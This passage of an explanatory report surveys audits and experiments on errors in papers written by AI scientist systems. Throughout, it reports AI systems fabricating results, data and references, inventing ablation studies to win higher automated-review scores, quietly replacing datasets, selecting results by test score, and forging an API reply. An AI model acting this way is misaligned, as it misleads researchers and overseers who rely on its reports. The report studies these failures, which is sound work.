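The same reviewer praised the comparisons for revealing why the penalty failed, and considered the effect of adding operators an important insight. The reviewer also objected that the system had tested only an LSTM, and suggested trying transformers, a type of network built around attention. But the system had already compared the LSTM with the attention version and a simpler network in the appendix. The reviewer probably had not read the appendix closely, and so missed the chart that contradicted the text.

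The other public reviewer, who gave the paper a 6 with low confidence, mostly restated the abstract, called the paper a good fit for the workshop and asked for experiments on other tasks. The reviewer didn't discuss the penalty's formula, the data or any of the charts.

Neither review mentions possible overlap between the training and test sets. But according to Yamada and colleagues, all three reviewers asked for a clearer explanation of why the penalty should encourage compositionality. The researcher at Idle Words considered this weakness fatal, while the reviewers treated it as something the authors could fix by explaining the intuition better or adding references. The researcher gave the paper 2 out of 10 and said it took about five minutes to find obvious flaws.

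That comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, since the researcher had the team's comments and knew that an AI system had written the paper. But the reviewers would have needed only the formula to raise the main objection. That objection concerns a version of the penalty that the program never applied. The researcher learned this from one of the team's comments and thought the embedding version made even less sense.

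The workshop's reviewers were stricter when flaws were easy to see. One of the system's two rejected papers, on the effect of mislabelled training data, had hard-to-read charts and question marks in place of some citations. Both of its reviewers gave it a 3, with confidence scores of 5 and 4, and one described it as a late draft. The accepted paper was much tidier, which probably helped it more than the quality of its experiment.

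### Which errors were visible in the manuscript

The table below sorts the main errors by whether a reader could have found them without the code.

| Error | Visible in the manuscript? | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention version described as no better than the LSTM | Yes, from the chart | Undermines the argument about deeper limitations |
| Rising validation loss described as falling accuracy | Yes, from the graph | Very little |
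| LSTM credited to a textbook | Yes, for a reader who knows the field | None |
| No good reason for the penalty to encourage compositionality | Yes, from the formula | Weakens the hypothesis |
| 100% accuracy on an easy task | Partly; the score looks suspicious, but explaining it took new runs | Limits what the attention result can show |
| Test expressions also used in training | Partly; simple arithmetic raises the suspicion | Removes most of the support for the main result |
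| Penalty applied to embeddings | No | The paper describes an experiment that the system did not run |
| Wrong settings listed | No | Makes the experiments harder to repeat |

A careful reader could have suspected the overlap. The paper's examples use single digits, and ten digits with four operators make only 400 expressions. After 1,000 random draws, only about 33 of those would remain unused, far too few for a test set of 200 new expressions. However, the paper also mentions "increased operator complexity" in the test set. A reader would naturally take that to mean longer expressions, and there are many more of those. Every expression in the printed function has just one operator, but a reviewer with doubts would have needed the code to know that.

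Apart from the weak hypothesis, most of the flaws a reader could confirm from the manuscript were cosmetic or concerned a side experiment. The two errors that most damaged the main result were in the code.

### A borderline accept

Despite these findings, Yamada and colleagues called the paper technically sound. They scored it 5 out of 10 by workshop standards (a borderline accept) and 4 out of 10 by those of the main conference (a borderline reject). They liked the simplicity of the task and the range of comparisons, but criticised the vague description of the penalty, the missing references and the limited experiments. Jeff Clune later told Scientific American that the system's papers were "okay but not great".

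The team's judgment that the paper was technically sound is hard to reconcile with its own remark that the overlap could significantly affect the reliability of the results. The team had built the system, which gave it a reason to be lenient, although it also published most of the evidence against the paper. A workshop can reasonably accept preliminary work with careless captions and few references, but it has much less reason to accept a negative result from a test that could hardly have produced a positive one. A simple fix would be to rerun the experiments with the training expressions kept out of the test set and the penalty applied to the hidden state.

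## How often do audits find errors in papers written by AI systems?

The workshop paper's makers found its worst errors only because they went back and read the code. A single case can't show how common such errors are, but several teams have audited larger sets of AI-written work. They checked the papers' claims against the papers' artifacts, earlier publications or a fresh analysis. The share of papers with a serious problem ranges from about one in twenty to three in four, depending on the system and on what the auditors counted.

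### The first AI Scientist

An audit from February 2025 is now mainly of historical interest. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the first version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. They ran the system themselves, so they could see all its code and results. They chose the topic, recommender systems that use less energy, and supplied a working program, a small set of film ratings and two ideas. The system added ten of its own ideas.

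Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system could not fix its coding errors. It wrote manuscripts about the other seven, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. Four also had obvious faults, such as missing figures, repeated sections or the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

Some experiments ran but were worthless, including one on e-fold cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers split their data into a fixed number of parts and test a model on each part after training it on the others. The e-fold version adjusts the number of parts, which is meant to save computing power. The system was supposed to try two, three, four and five parts, but it used two every time and never reran the ordinary method for comparison. Its results made e-fold look better than the ordinary method. Beel and colleagues say this is impossible because e-fold can save energy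 but cannot improve performance.

Seven manuscripts on one topic, all using the same dataset, are too few to estimate the rate reliably. Four out of seven is compatible with a true rate from roughly 20% to 90%. The second version of the system also works differently, and language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o.

### Originality

The first AI Scientist labelled all twelve ideas as novel. They included micro-batching, which is a well-known training technique, and e-fold cross-validation, even though the database the system searched already contained papers on it under that name.

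Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for the same problem in a larger sample. They asked 13 experts on language technology to search for earlier work behind 50 AI-written documents. Thirty-six were research proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four were proposals showcased in an earlier study, and ten were example papers by the first AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit.

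The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The other six remain unconfirmed because some authors could not be reached. Three of the ten AI Scientist papers were among the confirmed cases.

One confirmed case is a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Its method matches that of a 2023 paper step by step but uses different terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism detector, did not trace any of the confirmed cases to its source.

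The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have made them too ready to see it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts also had limited time and probably missed some sources. The sample contained no human-written proposals, so the study doesn't show whether people borrow less. The study also assessed only the proposals' originality, not their soundness.

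### Accuracy statement by statement

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, works on data from fields such as biology and materials science. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research goal. Kosmos then analyses the data and reads publications for up to 12 hours before writing its reports.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked expert scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three of these reports as supported or refuted. The experts didn't see the code or the publications that Kosmos had used, so they had to repeat the analysis in their own way or search the literature themselves. This tests whether a statement is true rather than whether the work behind it is sound, since a true statement could pass even if Kosmos's own analysis did not support it.

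The experts supported 79.4% of the statements, but the rate depended on the kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Supported | Number implied by the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

That leaves 21 refuted statements, an average of seven per report. The low figure for synthesis comes from only 19 statements, so the true share could plausibly lie between a third and four fifths. But the low figure fits a weakness that Mitchener and colleagues describe in one of Kosmos's studies. Kosmos correctly found which chemical pathway changed most in the brains of cooled mice. It then ruled out a competing explanation, even though the data lacked the measurements over time needed to do so.

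This matters because readers often want synthesis from a report. The system's developers also ran the check themselves, and they selected the three reports as representative.

### Claims that do not match the code

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written reports with their code. They built an auditing program called ReAgent and tried it on the output of AutoSOTA, an AI scientist system that tries to improve on the results of recently published papers. AutoSOTA's developers had released 188 repositories, which are folders meant to hold a report, its code and its experimental results.

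ReAgent audits a repository in two stages. In the static stage, it lists each claim in the report with its method, dataset, settings and reported score, then finds the corresponding code and checks the claim against it without running anything. In the dynamic stage, it runs the experiments and compares the results with the report. It may make small repairs, such as correcting a file path, but may not change the method. It labels each result "matched", "mismatched", "blocked" (something necessary was missing or unusable) or "not reproduced".

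Shen and colleagues could not audit 92 of the 188 repositories. Three had no report, ten had no code, and 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model file. To test ReAgent, the researchers established the right answers for the remaining 96 by hand. Three Claude models searched for possible static problems, and three of the researchers verified each one. The researchers also inspected the repositories in which the models had found nothing.

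The audit found at least one static problem in 28 of the 96 repositories (29%). The table shows ReAgent's seven categories, plus one for everything else.

| Static problem | What it means | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Different implementation | The code runs, but its main steps differ from the description | 10 |
| Data or label leakage | Test data or answers influence training, tuning or the choice of random seed | 7 |
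| Invented settings | The code ignores the reported settings or fixes them at arbitrary values | 4 |
| Missing implementation | The code lacks a method or component that the report describes | 4 |
| Dummy implementation | The component exists, but the program never really uses it | 1 |
| Hard-coded results | Someone or something typed the numbers into the code | 1 |
| Invented dataset | The code uses synthetic data or a small subset instead of the named dataset | 0 |
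| Other | Undocumented settings, missing software, exposed passwords and the like | 6 |

Outright fabrication was rare in this sample. In most cases the code was real but did something other than what the report described, or let test data leak. A few problems were minor. The seven main categories contain only 27 cases, so at least one of the 28 repositories was counted only for a problem in the "other" category.

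The reported scores were reproducible in 33 repositories (34%), but in eight of those the code didn't match the report, so only 25 passed both stages. Reproducing the scores alone would not have revealed the mismatches, which is a good reason to read the code as well as run it.

In one repository, the report credited a new technique with reducing the error on a standard test from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique. The result therefore gave readers no evidence that the credited technique worked.

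ReAgent was less reliable than the researchers. Its published accuracy figures imply that it caught 23 of the 28 repositories with static problems but also flagged 16 of the 68 without any. Counting its warnings alone would have given a problem rate of 41% instead of 29%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, given the same task, caught 19 and raised 47 false alarms. An older auditing method, which Shen and colleagues adapted for comparison, flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. An error rate from an automated auditor therefore means little unless people have checked the warnings.

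### Differences between newer systems

AutoSOTA is only one system, and error rates vary widely between systems. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave the same brief guidelines to three general-purpose coding agents: Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent wrote 39 papers, three on each of 13 computer science topics. Two of the researchers then compared each of the 117 papers with its code, logs and result files.

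| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings contradict the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan or the paper | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Across all three agents, 44 of the 117 papers (38%) contradicted their artifacts. This average isn't very informative, because one agent produced 30 of the cases and another only two. The second row includes some lesser faults, because Zhang and colleagues counted real publications with wrong details as false references.

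Codex had a low rate of contradictions partly because its projects were modest. It planned about six experiments per project, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its papers as pilot studies. Kimi Code usually announced a new, named method, but spent less than a third as long on each project as Claude Code did. A cautious agent makes fewer false claims, but its papers may also be less informative. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

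The design of the system matters as well as the model. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran five AI scientist systems on the same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system wrote 15 papers on five computing problems, such as reducing the cost of sending data between cloud servers. The auditors reran the code to check the reported score, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched for every reference in academic databases, and compared the described method with the code. They left out three papers per system when checking scores, because the scores for one problem depended on the hardware.

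| System | Score reproduced | Broke task rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, second version | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

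A system can do well on one check and badly on another. Almost all of DeepScientist's scores were reproducible, but a fifth of its references did not exist. The second version of The AI Scientist invented no references, yet fewer than half of its scores were reproducible. A conference that checked only references would therefore have learned little about the experiments.

ScientistOne was best or tied for best on every check, but Meng and colleagues built it to satisfy the standard behind their audit. The other systems also had to work on tasks they were not designed for. The AI Scientist needed so much adaptation that Meng and colleagues advise against comparing its results for task rules and for matching methods. Even ScientistOne produced a paper that describes a solver using a language model to guide its search, when the code never calls one.

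The largest human audit covers FARS, a system from the company Analemma that wrote 166 papers in a single public run. Tang, Sun and colleagues (*FARS*, 2026) recruited volunteers to review the papers and gave them the code, logs and raw output. The volunteers wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. They reported a formal integrity problem in 39 of those 140 papers (28%), across 47 reviews.

Reviewers described fabricated results in 21 reviews, invented methods or comparisons in 22, and invented citations in 16. In 64 reviews, they described problems with experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or the omission of unfavourable runs. They usually treated these as ordinary weaknesses rather than breaches of integrity, so the 28% leaves out many papers with serious flaws.

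Reviewers reported integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest score but in only 2% of those that gave a 6, the highest any paper received. Tang and colleagues conclude that such problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. The pattern may be partly circular, because a reviewer who finds a made-up result is likely to give a low score.

Tang and colleagues' data can't establish their claim that the reviewers reliably caught the most serious failures, because nobody independently determined how many fabricated results the papers contained, and 45 of the papers had only one reviewer. Two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the paper about FARS.

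*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested how language models behave when they can't complete a task honestly. Seven models each attempted 33 such tasks, for 231 runs. In one task, the data file contained column headings but no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported 2,400 rows of sensor readings and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the file. Human annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%). Including runs that were merely flawed raises the figure to 34.2%.

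These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often ordinary AI-written papers contain misconduct, because every task was a trap. Claude failed one task outright, GPT 5.2 failed two and Kimi failed twelve. Kimi also did worst in the audit by Zhang and colleagues.

Even these newer audits used models from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released much stronger ones. A stronger model may make fewer errors, but it may also attempt more complicated experiments that are harder to audit.

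### Unverifiable results and mistaken audits

A result that auditors cannot check may still be correct, so Shen and colleagues treated their 92 incomplete repositories as unverifiable, not inconsistent. The rate for all 188 repositories would be 15% if none of the incomplete ones had a static problem and 64% if all of them did. The reported 29% applies only to the repositories complete enough to audit, which may well have been better than the rest. Because AutoSOTA builds on published papers, some of the missing datasets and model files may never have been public.

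A failed reproduction is also ambiguous. In one repository, AutoSOTA reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent obtained only 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the experiment. It labelled the result "blocked" and did not conclude that the reported score was exaggerated. The summary figures include blocked runs as failures alongside real mismatches, so the 63 repositories that did not reproduce their scores cannot all be treated as cases of false results.

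Meng and colleagues had a similar problem with AutoResearchClaw. Five of its 15 programs relied on helper files that were missing when the auditors reran them, so the programs crashed and received a default score that differed from the one in the paper. The missing files are a real defect in the artifacts, but the mismatch doesn't show that the paper's score was wrong. AutoResearchClaw's three "invented" references were also less serious than that label suggests, because all three cited the same real paper under an informal title.

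Missing records limit what outsiders can check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that the developers had released code for 83% of them but random seeds or records of the runs for only 38%.

Auditors make mistakes too. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a reproduction project at ICML 2026 in which the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper's result was wrong. The reproduction had compared running times in different units. The paper's authors could point out this kind of mistake, but an AI-written paper may have no author who remembers the experiment.

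### Human-written papers

None of these audits applied the same checks to human-written papers, so they can't show that AI systems make more errors than people. The available figures for human research measure other things, but they suggest its error rate is far from zero.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and a machine-learning journal. The mistakes were most often in mathematics and formulas, and the average rose over time. Many mistakes in a formula don't affect a paper's conclusions, and some of the checker's findings may be false alarms, as many of ReAgent's were, so the average doesn't show that most of the papers were unsound. It also can't be compared with the share of AI-written papers that contradict their code.

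Human researchers also publish papers that don't match their code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 such discrepancies from 72 papers, using reproducibility reports and complaints that users had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Because they looked for known cases, their collection doesn't show how common the problem is.

Reproducibility studies offer the closest comparison with ReAgent's dynamic stage. Ding and colleagues cite one that examined 18 published studies involving language models, in which the researchers could not fully reproduce any of the studies they were able to run. They also cite evidence of data leakage in machine-learning research across 17 fields. By that standard, the 34% of AutoSOTA repositories that reproduced their scores doesn't look unusually low, although the samples are small and the criteria for success differ. The audits also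 found made-up results and references in AI-written papers, but the studies of human research did not measure how often people make up theirs.

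## How do these systems produce errors that the finished paper does not show?

An audit can show that a paper contradicts its code, but it can't always show how that happened. Two research teams have directly studied how errors arise. One ran controlled experiments on two existing AI scientist systems, and the other recorded what went wrong while building its own. Most of the errors they found came from routine steps, such as picking a dataset, keeping the best of several runs or revising a draft after feedback.

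### An invented task

In *The more you automate, the less you see* (2026), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested Agent Laboratory, which carries out a research idea with as much or as little human help as the user wants, and the second version of The AI Scientist. An earlier version of the paper (2025) contains the detailed results.

Luo and colleagues avoided well-known datasets by inventing a task, *symbolic pattern reasoning*, that as far as they know did not exist online. Language models learn from much of the public web, so a system might do well on a well-known dataset because its model has already seen the answers. A system might also choose a dataset because it is popular, and nobody could distinguish that from choosing it because it is easy.

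Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts only if it meets all of several conditions. For instance, the rule might require that there are exactly three triangles, the fourth shape is red, the number of squares is even, and the first triangle comes before the first circle. The AI scientist system receives labelled rows and has to devise a program that predicts the labels of new rows, test the program and write a paper about it. Because Luo and colleagues wrote the rules, they knew how hard each dataset was and what the best honest score would be.

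### Choosing the benchmarks

Researchers compare methods on *benchmarks*, which are shared datasets with an agreed way of scoring. Luo and colleagues gave each system a list of 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty and told it to choose four. They hid the difficulty by giving the benchmarks random five-letter names and shuffling the list for every run. Each benchmark came with a reference score, presented as the best result so far, and the easier benchmarks had higher reference scores.

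Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list. It did so in 779 of the 945 runs in which it made a choice (82.4%). Random selection would pick those four about once in 4,800 runs. Removing the reference scores hardly changed the figure (79.6%). The list was in random order, so choosing this way doesn't favour easy benchmarks, but it has no scientific basis either.

The AI Scientist responded to the reference scores. Luo and colleagues had it generate 1,000 research ideas with the scores and 1,000 without. About a third of the ideas named specific benchmarks, and the table shows how difficult those benchmarks were.

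| Reference scores | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Shown | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |

A reader of a paper based on one of these ideas would see results on a few benchmarks, but no sign that the system had skipped harder ones.

The system shifted towards easy benchmarks only when it could see the reference scores, so those scores probably caused the shift. The system wasn't necessarily trying to make good results easier to get, though. A high reference score is difficult to beat, and the system chose its benchmarks before running any experiments, so it had no results showing where its method would do well. Its instructions also required it to justify the choice partly by how the benchmarks matched its "algorithm's strengths", which does little to encourage a demanding test. Whatever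 the reason, the method would face an easier test than readers would assume.

### Replacing the data

To look for data leakage, Luo and colleagues gave the systems a dataset in which they had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. In some runs they flipped labels only in the validation and test data, and in others they flipped them in the training data as well. Even if a program had learned the rule behind the original labels perfectly, its predictions would not match the flipped ones, so its test score should be about 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

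Each system completed 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71% where the limit was 70%. The AI Scientist exceeded it five times, scoring 80.3% once, 97.5% once and 100% three times.

The code showed a different cause from the one the test was designed to catch. In all six runs, the system had used only part of the data or had generated a new dataset. A generated dataset has no flipped labels, so the ceiling no longer applies and a perfect score is possible. Agent Laboratory also generated its own data in a run that stayed below the ceiling. According to its log, it did this to make training or prototyping faster.

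Trying out code on a small or artificial dataset is normal, but it becomes a serious error when a later step treats the trial as the real experiment. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change of dataset, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes didn't either. A reader would see a score from a real run and assume it was for the dataset named in the paper.

Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores, but they did not test that explanation separately. They found no evidence that either system had peeked at the test data. This makes large leaks less likely, but the method could easily miss small ones. For example, nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Even if peeking had raised one of those scores by five points, the score would still have been far below the ceiling.

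### Choosing what to measure

A paper can also mislead by reporting only the most flattering measure. To test for this, Luo and colleagues created two measures that were equally reasonable. *Shape-weighted accuracy* gives each row a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it:

shape-weighted accuracy = total weight of correctly labelled rows ÷ total weight of all rows

*Colour-weighted accuracy* does the same with colours. The team then mislabelled some of the test rows with the most shapes, or some of those with the most colours, which lowered one measure more than the other. For example, when rows with the most colours were mislabelled, a simple program scored 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by colour. A system that selected the measure with the higher score would report only the 66.6%.

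Agent Laboratory's choice of which measures to report depended much more on the order in which the instructions listed them than on the scores. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the mislabelling counted against it. When colour came first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only shape, which happened to be the more flattering choice. Those three runs would look like cherry-picking without the other 37 for comparison.

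The AI Scientist often reported both measures, but in 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither and used others instead, including training loss, which is a poor indicator of how a method handles new cases. Luo and colleagues concluded that the systems were unreliable at following the specification and found no clear evidence of deliberate misuse. The finished paper could still mislead, because a reader cannot tell that the user asked for different measures.

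### Choosing a winner by its test score

The clearest flaw was in how the systems choose between experiments. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist both run many versions of a project and use a language model to decide which one to develop or report. Agent Laboratory's evaluator rates each candidate from 0 to 1, while The AI Scientist's compares all the candidates at once. Test scores should not affect this choice.

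Luo and colleagues selected five candidates from each of 20 research projects. Within each project, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The team then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score and vice versa, and left everything else unchanged. An evaluator that ignored test scores would make the same choices before and after the swap.

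The team repeated the choice ten times per project, which gave 200 choices in each condition.

| Rank on training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist, original | The AI Scientist, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
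| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the swap, The AI Scientist chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory changed less, but it also chose the best candidate much less often. Ten repeats of the same project are not independent, so the results are less certain than they would be with 200 independent choices, but The AI Scientist's increase is still far too large to dismiss as chance.

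Luo and colleagues found that both programs show the evaluator the test scores, which favours candidates with better results. This builds post-hoc selection into the software. The AI Scientist selects this way at the end of each stage of its search, so test scores can influence a project's direction several times before the system starts writing the paper.

The paper then reports a number from an actual run, and anyone who reran the winning program would probably get a similar one. Only the record of the other candidates shows that the number was the best of several.

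These experiments used language models available in 2025. A stronger model might well stop picking the first four items on a list, but it wouldn't necessarily fix the selection problem, because the software would still show it the test scores.

### A false gain from sorted images

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works more like a new research student. A person gives it a published paper and its code. The system looks for a weakness in the method and changes the code until the results beat the original. Because it uses the coding agent Claude Code, it can handle larger programs than the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested.

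One of the source papers was about recognising unfamiliar images, which are those that don't belong to any category on a given list. A program gives every image a score, and unfamiliar images should score higher than familiar ones. Evaluation code in this field normally processes the images in batches, with the familiar ones first. Jr. AI Scientist often wrote code that adjusted an image's score using statistics from its batch. But each batch contained only one kind of image, so those statistics revealed whether the image was familiar.

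A made-up example shows how this can produce a false gain. Suppose familiar images score 0.4 on average and unfamiliar ones 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random unfamiliar image will score higher than a random familiar one about 76% of the time. The program then moves each score halfway towards the average of its batch. With large batches, the group averages stay at about 0.4 and 0.6, but the standard deviation falls to 0.1. The two groups now overlap less, so the unfamiliar image scores higher about 92% of the time.

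The program hasn't become any better at recognising images. If every batch contained an equal mix of both kinds, all the scores would move towards the same average, and the figure would go back to 76%.

This is data leakage, even though the method never reads the test labels. A check for label use could therefore miss it. A paper might describe the step as normalising the scores within each batch, which sounds routine. A reader would have to know how the evaluation code groups the images to see the problem. Miyai and colleagues say that an expert would recognise the mistake immediately, and none of the three papers they released relied on such a method.

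The system's search made mistakes of this kind more likely. It could try up to 50 rounds of changes and stopped at the first working version that beat the original. Under this rule, a change that raised the score could be accepted even if it was invalid or raised the score only by luck. If a useless change has a one in twenty chance of beating the original by accident, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their system's improvements may have been due to chance and might not carry over to other datasets.

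They expected invalid shortcuts to remain a problem as coding agents improve, because the agents lack expertise in particular fields. That may be too pessimistic, since a stronger model could know a field's conventions better. But it would also be better at finding new ways to raise a score, some of which might be invalid.

### Experiments invented for a reviewer

Jr. AI Scientist writes its paper after the experiments are finished. A writing agent produces a draft, receives feedback and revises the text, and the system repeats this process three times. Some of the feedback comes from automated reviewers that judge the draft by the standards of a machine-learning conference.

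During development, an automated reviewer sometimes flagged a paper for having too few ablation studies, which test a method's parts one at a time. The writing agent often added descriptions of ablation studies that nobody had run. The revised paper then got a higher review score.

When the reviewer reasonably asked for more evidence, the writing agent invented experiments, because it was working from finished results and could not run new ones. A paper with more relevant experiments should normally score higher, and the reviewer, which saw only the manuscript, gave the invented studies the same credit as real ones. According to Miyai and colleagues, someone would have to check the result files to discover the fabrication.

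An automated reviewer could also give a worse paper a higher score. The team generated six papers from each of three source papers and chose one from each set after examining the text, results and code. In one set, an automated reviewer called DeepReviewer gave the chosen paper 6 out of 10 and two others 6.25 and 6.50. When the team read those two, they found more invented numbers and unsupported claims than in the chosen one.

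Two papers are too few to show that fabrication generally raises scores, and the score differences were small. But anyone who had submitted the highest-scoring paper would have picked a less accurate one.

### Seeking approval without intent

A system can produce misleading papers without any intention to deceive. It only has to generate several versions and keep the one an evaluator rates highest. If the evaluator sees only the text, this process rewards whatever makes the text more convincing, including made-up evidence. For example, the system can invent an ablation study in one paragraph, with whatever result supports the paper's argument, while a real study takes computing time and may have a disappointing result.

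People's instructions can strengthen this tendency. Miyai and colleagues told their feedback agent to compare the manuscript with the code and results and report any discrepancies. They also told it not to suggest new experiments, which makes sense if the writing agent can't run them. But the same instructions said that "instead of flagging claims as overstated", it should suggest ways to make them more compelling. The agent therefore had to look for biased interpretations while helping to make the paper more persuasive.

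Similar incentives can affect a whole research community. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use game theory to model authors who either aim for acceptance or do exploratory research, and reviewers who either check papers carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. In their main numerical example, acceptance adds 1 unit to an author's payoff, while doing acceptance-oriented work subtracts 0.1 units and doing exploratory work subtracts 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and for superficial reviewers these rates are swapped.

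If *y* is the share of reviews that are superficial, an author can expect these returns:

acceptance-oriented work: 0.35 + 0.2*y*

exploratory work: 0.45 − 0.2*y*

The two are equal when *y*, the share of superficial reviews, is 0.25. Above that, aiming for acceptance is the better strategy, even if most reviewers still prefer exploratory work. If both kinds of work took the same effort, this would be true only when more than half of the reviews were superficial. Making acceptance-oriented papers easier to produce therefore changes what authors do even if reviewing stays the same.

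Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't predict what will happen at any real conference. Acceptance-oriented papers in the model can still be sound. But the model does show that ordinary rewards can make authors drift towards pleasing reviewers without anyone planning it.

### Tasks with no honest way to finish

An AI scientist system also has to decide what to do when an experiment is impossible. SciIntegrity-Bench tests this with a set of traps, and Yang and colleagues found problems in 34.2% of 231 runs by seven language models. The problems were concentrated in a few of the 11 kinds of task, which had 21 runs each.

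| Difficulty or temptation | Any problem | Explicit misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| A required tool or procedure is unavailable | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Data are missing | 80.9% | 33.3% |
| A written procedure has gaps | 61.9% | 23.8% |
| Data show a correlation but not a cause | 52.3% | 19.0% |
| Test data are available during tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Some measures are more flattering than others | 0% | 0% |

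The last two rows match the findings of Luo and colleagues, who found no peeking and no deliberate misuse of measures. The two studies aren't fully independent, because one of the tasks about test data uses the same coloured-shapes puzzle. Yang and colleagues think models have learned explicit rules of data science, such as keeping test data separate, but have not learned to stop when essential evidence is missing.

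In one task, Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to use a particular Claude model through Anthropic's online service to analyse interviews, but it had no access key. It wrote a fake reply from the service, complete with a message number and usage statistics, and reported its analysis as if the request had succeeded. Even someone who glanced at the project's files would find the fabrication hard to spot, because they would see a plausible reply where they expected one.

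Sometimes a model identified the problem but continued anyway. One task was to estimate the effect of advertising on sales at a company that set its advertising budget according to the previous month's sales. High sales therefore led to more advertising, which made it hard to tell how much advertising increased sales. Google's Gemini mentioned a possible way to deal with this in a code comment, but then used a simpler method and claimed a return on advertising of about 1,099% without expressing any doubt.

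In other cases, the report did mention a problem. A model might write in the limitations section that its data were inadequate, but leave its main findings and recommendations unchanged. This caveat does little to help a reader who acts on the findings.

The instructions also made honesty harder by telling the models never to give up because of errors, missing data or uncertainty, although the software did include a command for quitting. Some of the failures may therefore come from obeying a bad instruction more than from a general tendency to fabricate.

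### How well the remedies worked

Yang and colleagues tested this by removing the pressure to finish. They ran each of the seven models three times on each of the three tasks with missing data, for 63 runs with the pressure and 63 without it.

| Result | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with synthetic data | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Fabrication without disclosure | 20.6% | 3.2% |

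The models were much more open about what they had done once the instructions no longer forbade them to stop. Yang and colleagues conclude that pressure hardly affects whether a model makes up data, but does affect whether it admits it.

The second half of that conclusion depends on how they counted. If the first row includes the undisclosed cases, the use of made-up data barely changed. If it excludes them, the total fell substantially, from 78% to 59%. Either way, more than half of the runs without pressure still used made-up data, so better instructions were not enough to prevent it.

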